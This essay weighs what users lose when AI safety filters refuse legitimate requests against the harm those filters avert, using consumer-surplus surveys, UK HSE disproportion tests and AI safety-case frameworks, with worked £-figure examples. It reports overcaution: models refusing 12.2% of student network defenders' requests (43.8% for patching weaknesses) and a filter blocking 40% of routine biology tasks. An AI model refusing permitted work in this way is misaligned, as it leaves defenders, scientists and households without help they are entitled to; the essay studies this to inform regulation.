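The best-known figures value all generative AI together. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal that Americans gained about $97bn of consumer surplus from these tools in 2024 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). Four large providers earned only about $7bn from them in the United States that year. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) shows the calculation behind the estimate, which multiplies $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months.

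The method came from earlier work on free digital services. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) asked people how much compensation they would want for losing access to such services. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to samples of American AI users. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a single amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. They then drew a demand curve from the share who refused each amount and calculated the average.

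| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean compensation wanted for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation wanted | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus a year | $116bn | $172bn |

The average for July 2025 is the same $98 that Collis and Brynjolfsson used for 2024, so the rise from $97bn to $116bn comes from counting more users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183bn for July 2026. There were more users than in March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

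These totals are sensitive to a minority of people who value AI very highly. In March 2026, 12% of respondents turned down even $500, and the researchers capped their valuations at that amount. If the least each of them would accept were $1,000, the mean would rise by about $60 and the total by about $83bn a year.

The totals could also be too high. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. The sample may also contain unusually keen users. About a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of all adults if the sample were typical of AI users. Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9% of US consumers were paying one of the four main providers in April 2026. The survey also counted subscriptions paid for by employers and services from other companies, which explains part of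 the gap but perhaps not all of it.

### Why an average misprices a refusal

The survey behind the $172bn figure asked people about losing every AI tool for a month. If a developer's filter refuses 1% of legitimate requests across the whole American market, the developer would misuse the survey by claiming that users lose 1% of $172bn, or about $1.7bn a year. A user whose request is refused can still use that model for other requests, and can probably use every other model too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several AI tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, possibly because the tools are close substitutes.

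The refused requests may also be worth more or less than the average request. Someone who asks 200 questions a month and wants $124.50 to give up AI for a month values each question at about 62 cents on average. If she could choose which question to lose, she would pick one that hardly mattered. But she can't choose what a filter blocks, so she might lose a request for a joke that is worth nothing to her or a question about pesticide on her child's coat that is worth far more than 62 cents.

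The average user is also unlike most users. Half would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, and using AI at work added another $9.10. The estimate for a filter that mostly affects one group should therefore come from that group. The developer could take a random sample of the legitimate requests its filter blocked, sort them by type, and ask the people who made them what they did next and what they lost by being blocked.

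### A £30m safeguard with a £40m limit

To see how much the substitution step matters, suppose a filter averts £8m of harm a year. The disproportion factor is 5, so the developer may decline the filter only if the sacrifice exceeds £40m a year. The filter costs the developer £30m a year, with £20m in running costs and £10m in lost profit.

The filter also blocks 15 million everyday questions, worth £1 each to the people who asked them, and 50,000 expert tasks, worth £300 each. Users therefore lose £30m before they look for substitutes. Everyday users can recover most of their loss elsewhere, but experts find this harder.

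| £m a year | Everyday questions | Expert tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before substitution | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Recovered by other means | 13.5 | 7.5 | 21 |
| Restored by vetted access | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Net loss | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

Users recover £24m of the £30m, or 80%. Whether the developer must fit the filter depends on which of their losses count:

| Sacrifice counted | Total | Must the developer fit the filter? |
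|---|---|---|
| Developer's costs only | £30m | Yes |
| Developer's costs and users' gross loss | £60m | No |
| Developer's costs and users' net loss | £36m | Yes |

The developer may decline the filter if users recover less than two-thirds of their loss, because the unrecovered part would then exceed £10m and push the total above the £40m limit. Without vetted access, users would recover 70% and the total would be £39m, just within the limit.

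A developer could get a different answer by surveying only experts without vetted access, who recover half of their loss. Applying that rate to everyone would put users' net loss at £15m and the total at £45m, which would excuse the developer. An inspector should therefore check that respondents resemble the users whose requests the filter blocks.

The disproportion factor also determines whether users' losses change the answer. In this example, their net loss changes it only if the factor is at least 3.75 but below 4.5, while their gross loss changes it for any factor from 3.75 up to 7.5. Cost forecasts can easily be wrong by more than £4m, the gap between the £36m total and the £40m limit.

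### Counting the same loss twice

The £10m of lost profit and the £6m of users' losses can overlap if the developer measures them carelessly. Suppose the programmer who values a model at £50 a month and pays £20 for it costs the developer £5 to serve. If he cancels because of the filter and finds no substitute, he loses £30 of surplus and the developer loses £15 of profit, a total of £45. If the developer added its £15 to the full £50 instead, it would get £65, because it would count his £20 fee twice.

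Users' losses should therefore be net of what they pay. Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains that its question already does this, because people who give up a product know they will no longer have to buy it. A developer that subtracted the subscription fee from those valuations would deduct it twice and understate the loss.

A developer's claims about lost profit and substitution also have to be consistent. When customers move to a rival, the developer loses more profit, but the customers lose less because the rival gives them much of what they wanted. A developer therefore can't easily claim both that many customers will leave for competitors and that they will find nothing to replace the blocked function.

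Payments between the developer and its users change who bears a loss, but not its size. If the developer pays £2m in refunds for wrongful refusals, its cost rises by £2m and users' net loss falls from £6m to £4m. If it recovers £5m of its running costs by raising prices, users bear that £5m. The developer should record both transfers, but the total is still £36m, as long as no users cancel because of the higher price.

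### Losses that fall on a few people

In the example, expert tasks make up about 0.3% of the blocked requests but three-quarters of the net loss. If 5 million people asked the everyday questions, they lose 30p each a year. If 5,000 experts attempted the expert tasks and vetted access fully restores the function to 2,000 of them, the other 3,000 lose £1,500 each. The gross disproportion test would give the same result if all 5,003,000 people lost £1.20 each, so assessors have good reason to record the largest individual losses as well as the total.

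Losses concentrated on a few people are often easier to fix. A developer could check the identities of 3,000 experts, but it would be absurd to vet 5 million people to save them 30p each. But if the test counts only the developer's own costs, it leaves out the £3m that vetted access restores, and the developer may see vetting purely as an expense.

Network defenders are one group with concentrated losses. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending computer systems in a competition. The models, all from 2024, refused or gave unhelpfully vague answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for requests for help fixing weaknesses before an attacker could use them, and zero for requests for help reading activity logs. Newer models may do better, but their rates could still differ this way between tasks,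 which a single overall rate would not show.

The same study suggests why vetted access needs a proper check. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission or were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models may have treated claims of permission as a trick, because an attacker could make the same claims. Checking the user's account could provide better evidence of permission than a statement in the conversation. This would matter most for defensive software that runs by itself, because it may be unable to reword a request or ask a colleague, as a student could.

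For biologists, the filter is often a bigger obstacle than the model. In one setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused only 4% of routine tasks, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40% before they reached the model. Vetted access could restore much of this work if the developer relaxed the filter for checked accounts. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard as a consumer assistant open to everyone. They also found that most setups refused routine research more often than tasks with a hidden danger. The researchers had deliberately disguised those dangers, but the result still suggests that some of the losses to scientists bring little protection.

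Vetted access does much less for people who can't afford professional advice. UCLA Anderson Review reports that households use ChatGPT to look for jobs, fix their plumbing and explain algebra to their children. If ChatGPT refused to help, a richer family could call a plumber or hire a tutor, so the refusal would probably hurt a poorer family more. Households that had not adopted ChatGPT tended to be older and have lower incomes, so a survey of current users would miss many people who might need this help later.

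These people have no professional licence to show a developer, and they may not know that a better answer exists elsewhere. A more precise filter would help them most. When the model still has to refuse, it could give them the phone number of a free advice service, and the developer could ask a sample of users whether they called and got an answer.

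## Whether counting users' losses turns the test into ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Counting users' losses makes the gross disproportion test look more like an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which also includes everyone's costs. But the test still gives extra weight to safety, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not. A regulator could count users' losses and still require a safeguard that costs several times as much as the harm it averts.

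Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, set out to resolve the apparent conflict between cost-benefit analysis and the gross disproportion test, as some regulators interpret it. That conflict is about how much weight safety gets, which is a separate question from whose costs enter the comparison.

### Three rules for the same filter

The £30m filter from the previous section shows how the two questions interact. Write B for the harm a safeguard averts in a year, D for the developer's cost, U for users' net loss and F for the disproportion factor. For the filter, in millions of pounds, B is 8, D is 30 and U is 6, while F is 5. A regulator that counted users' losses could require a safeguard whenever it met one of these conditions:

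- Full weighting: D + U ≤ F × B. Safety gets extra weight against everybody's costs.
- Split weighting: D ≤ F × (B − U). Safety gets extra weight only against the developer's cost.
- Ordinary cost-benefit analysis: D + U ≤ B. Safety gets no extra weight.

| Rule | Comparison for the filter | Must the developer fit it? | Largest user loss at which it must |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's rule, which ignores U | £30m against £40m | Yes | No limit |
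| Full weighting | £36m against £40m | Yes | £10m |
| Split weighting | £30m against £10m | No | £2m |
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | £36m against £8m | No | None, because D alone exceeds B |

Split weighting is easier to understand when rearranged as D ÷ F + U ≤ B. The developer's £30m counts as £6m and the users' £6m counts in full, so the total of £12m exceeds the £8m of harm. Full weighting would also reduce the users' £6m to £1.2m, making the total £7.2m, which is less than the harm.

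HSE's rule on transferred risk already subtracts harm to health from the benefit before applying the disproportion factor, as split weighting would. Split weighting would treat a biologist's wasted afternoon the same way as an injury of equal monetary value.

Split weighting never requires a safeguard if users would lose more from it than it saves victims, however high the factor. When the safeguard costs the developer nothing, split weighting gives the same answer as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a developer could avert £8m of harm, at no cost to itself, by having its model refuse all requests on a subject, but users would lose £9m. Neither split weighting nor cost-benefit analysis would require the refusals. Full weighting would require them unless users' losses exceeded £40m, and HSE's rule would require them whatever users lost.

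### What the extra weight is for

The right rule depends on why safety gets extra weight. If the reason concerns the harm, the extra weight applies no matter who bears the burden of preventing that harm, which favours full weighting. If the reason concerns the developer's money, it doesn't justify discounting a user's loss, which favours split weighting.

HSE says the extra weight partly compensates for imprecise comparisons of costs and benefits. Imprecision alone would not justify it, since an estimate can be too high as well as too low. But overestimating a risk mostly wastes money, while HSE argues that mistakes lead to more unexpected deaths and injuries as the risk rises.

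That argument still holds when the loss falls on users, as long as they can recover from it. If a filter turns out to be unnecessary, the developer can loosen it, and a chemistry student who spent a month using textbooks has lost little. The argument fails when a refusal endangers the user's health, as it might for a farm worker who has spilled pesticide on his skin, because wrongly refusing can then kill someone, just as wrongly answering can.

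A careful estimate may already allow for the uncertainty. Suppose the developer's best guess is £8m, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true figure is £100m. The average is then £17.2m, more than twice the best guess. An assessor who uses £17.2m for B shouldn't allow for the uncertainty again through the factor. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, so it supports more extra weight for a nerve agent filter than for a check on what a model buys.

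Another reason for the extra weight is that a company may profit from a risk that other people run. In *The practical value of a life*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2018) describe a chemical factory. Society wants its products, it provides jobs and its shareholders make money, but some workers and neighbours risk their health or their lives. The managers usually don't face these dangers themselves, so they are tempted to take risks.

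This is a good reason to discount the company's own money, but it doesn't apply to the chemistry student, who endangers nobody by asking a harmless question and earns nothing from the model. If it were the only reason for the factor, split weighting would be right.

But Ale and colleagues also object that cost-benefit analysis assumes everything has a market price, whereas people exposed to someone else's risk never put their lives up for sale. They argue that asking these people what they would pay to be safer is more like demanding a ransom, and the answer depends on what they can afford. A stranger who might die in a nerve agent attack could make that complaint against everyone who benefits from the risk, including the student. His safety therefore deserves some extra weight against her loss, though probably less than against the developer's costs, because she doesn't decide which safeguards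 to leave out.

Public aversion to disaster concerns the harm, so it applies equally whether the developer or its users bear the burden of a safeguard. HSE wants the judgement of gross disproportion to reflect society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. At £2m a death, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 4,000 people comes to an expected £8m of harm a year, the same as four separate deaths a year. HSE's approach would give more weight to preventing the attack.

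The same argument does not justify giving extra weight to small, scattered harms, such as a model's occasional bad advice about lifting furniture. HSE also limits the argument. It expects duty-holders to consider how many people an accident could kill at once, but they need to consider other public concerns, such as dread, only where regulations or official guidance call for it. The fear that nerve agents cause would therefore not justify extra weight by itself.

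Some people will doubt that aversion to disaster deserves any weight, since ten deaths are as bad for the victims whether or not they happen together. Ale and colleagues point out that approving a pesticide can also have catastrophic effects, even though the casualties come one by one. A regulator that gave extra weight only to large accidents would protect those victims less because their deaths were less conspicuous.

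All these reasons probably contribute something, so the best rule may lie between full and split weighting. A regulator could divide the factor of 5 into two parts that multiply to 5, one for the harm (call it k) and one for the developer's money (5 ÷ k). The condition for the filter is then

30 ÷ (5 ÷ k) + 6 ≤ 8 × k,

which is true if k is at least 3. If the reasons that concern the harm justify tripling it, the developer must fit the filter. If they justify only doubling it, the developer may decline. HSE's guidance doesn't divide its factors this way, and had no need to while only the duty-holder's costs counted.

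### The case for dropping the extra weight

Supporters of ordinary cost-benefit analysis can argue that spending too much on one danger leaves less for others. The £30m that the filter costs could probably avert far more than £8m of harm on the roads or in hospitals.

Ale and colleagues reply that one can imagine making an industry less safe and spending the savings on road safety, but no method exists for doing so in practice. If a regulator excuses the developer from fitting the filter, the developer keeps the £30m. This reply is convincing about the developer's money but much less so about users' losses, because a biologist gets her answer as soon as the filter is off, without any scheme to transfer the savings to her.

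Ale and colleagues don't defend the *Edwards* test either. They find it hard to use because nobody has defined "disproportional" or said how to measure the costs and the risk. They don't think prices for lives solve the problem, because the prices vary so widely: their list includes $2.3m for British transport and $7m as an American average. If the filter's £8m were based on the British figure, using the American one would raise it to about £24m. Split weighting would then require the filter, with £30m against about £92m, but cost-benefit analysis still would not.

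They conclude that some of these choices need a political debate, and that politicians can't avoid it forever by relying on other people's decisions. On that view, no formula can determine how much a stranger's safety should count against a user's convenience. But people can argue about a regulator's rule and factor if it publishes them. If each developer chooses its own, outsiders may never find out what it chose.

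### Climbing frames and loose bolts

HSE takes a different approach when the people at risk also get the benefit. *Children's play and leisure* contains a statement that HSE agreed with the Play Safety Forum in 2012 and still endorses. Under that statement, playground providers should weigh the risks against the benefits and accept that even life-threatening injuries remain possible. They don't have to make sure that risks are "continually reduced".

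For example, a council could prevent some broken arms by replacing a three-metre climbing frame with a two-metre one. Under HSE's cost-benefit checklist, the lost fun would not count as a cost, so the council would have to choose the lower frame if its price was about the same. The play statement would allow the council to keep the higher frame because children learn from the challenge.

HSE wants play providers to control risks that add nothing to play, such as a loose bolt left by poor maintenance. AI developers could similarly distinguish risks that come with a benefit from those that don't. If a programmer lets a model edit his files without asking, some of the danger comes with the convenience he wants. But a bug that deletes the wrong folder benefits nobody, so that convenience doesn't justify leaving the bug in.

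HSE's *Sensible and proportionate risk in local government* extends the idea beyond playgrounds. It tells councils not to lose sight of an event's benefits when they decide what steps are necessary for it to go ahead. This gives the public's benefits some influence over precautions, which the checklist does not allow, but neither document explains how much. For play, HSE recommends sensible adult judgement over complicated calculations, so that guidance contains no factor an AI regulator could use.

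Ball and Ball-King (2021), in *Health, the Outdoors and Safety*, trace excessive caution outdoors to the classification of injury as a public health issue in the mid-20th century, which shifted attention from what keeps people healthy to what harms them. Caution also grew because workplace safety methods spread to parks and woods. British workplace law protects non-employees too, and nobody had developed separate procedures for public places. Ball and Ball-King describe the country park in *Tomlinson*, where a young man severely injured his spine diving into a lake. The park had over 160,000 visitors a year, and the council had tried for years to stop visitors swimming by putting up signs, handing out leaflets and planting reeds along the shore. Someone also proposed dumping ballast on the beaches to make them muddy.

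Landowners face a similar problem with trees. According to Ball and Ball-King, standard methods of risk assessment, such as those in standard 31010, do not account for the benefits of trees, which include better health, wildlife and beauty. They want policymakers to use a "compensatory" process, in which health benefits can offset health risks. Such a process would count a user's loss of health in full, as split weighting does.

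Too much caution can also damage support for safety. Ball and Ball-King (2013) warned in *Safety management and public spaces* that the term "risk assessment" increasingly invited ridicule from the British public. AI safeguards could invite the same ridicule if a model won't say how to wash pesticide off a child's coat. A regulator should worry about losing public trust through pointless refusals, as HSE worries about losing it after a disaster.

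The comparison with play becomes less useful as fewer of the people at risk are also people who benefit. The swimmer chose to dive. Roadside trees are a less clear case, because a passenger killed when a car hits one may have enjoyed the view but had no say in keeping the tree. The victim of a nerve agent attack gained nothing from the chemistry student's answer.

### People who get only the risk

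*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, proposes a way to deal with that separation. It sets out a structure for a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. In a balanced argument, safety is one ethical principle among several, and the developer should not achieve it by unjustifiably sacrificing others, such as fairness and people's autonomy.

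The developer has to show that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. It must also eliminate unacceptable combinations, such as risk without any benefit for one group. The developer would therefore have to justify either using a filter that blocks biologists or leaving it off.

This condition could override all three formulas. Suppose a filter would cost users £500m and avert £8m of harm to people who never benefit from the model. The developer could leave out the filter under every formula, including full weighting at a factor of 10. The BIG argument would still fail, because the potential victims would bear all of the risk without sharing in the benefit.

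A developer could satisfy the condition too easily by citing indirect benefits, such as medicines that biologists develop with the model's help, because any widely used model probably benefits everyone indirectly. Requiring the developer to show that each group's benefit was reasonably large compared with its risk would protect strangers better.

Habli and colleagues offer no disproportion factor. They expect proportionality judgements to rest on some form of risk-benefit analysis, with trade-offs that the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, can challenge and accept. One of their examples suggests how to protect users without putting a price on their losses. A satellite system for detecting wildfires must identify 95% of the active fires in its images. It also may not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month, because false alarms send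 firefighters to the wrong place. A regulator could similarly require an AI filter to make mistaken refusals no more often than the best existing filter.

### Counting only losses that pass three checks

A regulator that doesn't trust developers' estimates could still count users' losses, but only those that the developer has evidence for, that remain after users have turned to substitutes or vetted access, and that a better design would not avoid. HSE similarly counts a developer's own costs only if they are necessary.

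Suppose an independent evaluator finds good evidence for only £5m of the £6m that users lose from the filter. A more precise version would cost the developer another £1m a year and save users £2m of that £5m. The figures to compare are then £31m for the developer and £3m for users.

| Rule | Original figures | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | £36m against £40m: required | £34m against £40m: required |
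| Harm doubled, developer's cost divided by 2.5 | £18m against £16m: excused | £15.4m against £16m: required |
| Split weighting | £30m against £10m: excused | £31m against £25m: excused |
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | £36m against £8m: excused | £34m against £8m: excused |

The checks change the answer only under the rule in the second row, so the regulator still has to choose a weighting. That choice could depend on who bears the risk. When users risk only their own files or money, there is little reason to give safety extra weight against their convenience, so split weighting seems fair. When an attack could kill many strangers, the strongest reasons for the extra weight concern the harm, so full weighting is closer to right. In both cases the regulator should subtract any harm to refused users' health from the filter's benefit, since a death caused by a refusal is no less serious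 than one caused by misuse.

The condition about better design would achieve little if developers could wait until a model was finished to consider safeguards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise existing work on safety cases for frontier AI because it concentrates on the decision to release a model. They compare models with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights don't crash. They suggest that developers could, for example, change how they train a model to limit its ability to help with weapons.

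By the time a model is ready for release, an imprecise filter may be the only safeguard still available. The developer could then truthfully say that it had no more precise option, although it might have had better ones a year earlier. An inspector should therefore ask which safeguards the developer considered before training began. Limiting dangerous abilities during training may leave scientists with a less useful model than a filter would, so acting earlier isn't always better, but the developer should have compared the two.

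The evidence condition also has a weakness. A company that is content to refuse all requests on a subject has no reason to find out what its users lose, and if only the company can supply evidence, their loss will count as zero. The regulator should accept evidence from users as well, as the FDA did when patients asked it to return alosetron to the market.

Victims need some protection from a strict evidence rule too. Ale and colleagues say the worst kind of decision gives one group immediate, fairly certain benefits while another faces an uncertain future threat to life. If both sides needed equally firm evidence, the group with the immediate benefits would nearly always win. A developer can measure mistaken refusals by running a filter on real requests for a week, but no comparable trial is possible for nerve agent attacks. A regulator can therefore reasonably expect a measurement of what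 users lose and accept a well-explained range of estimates for the harm.
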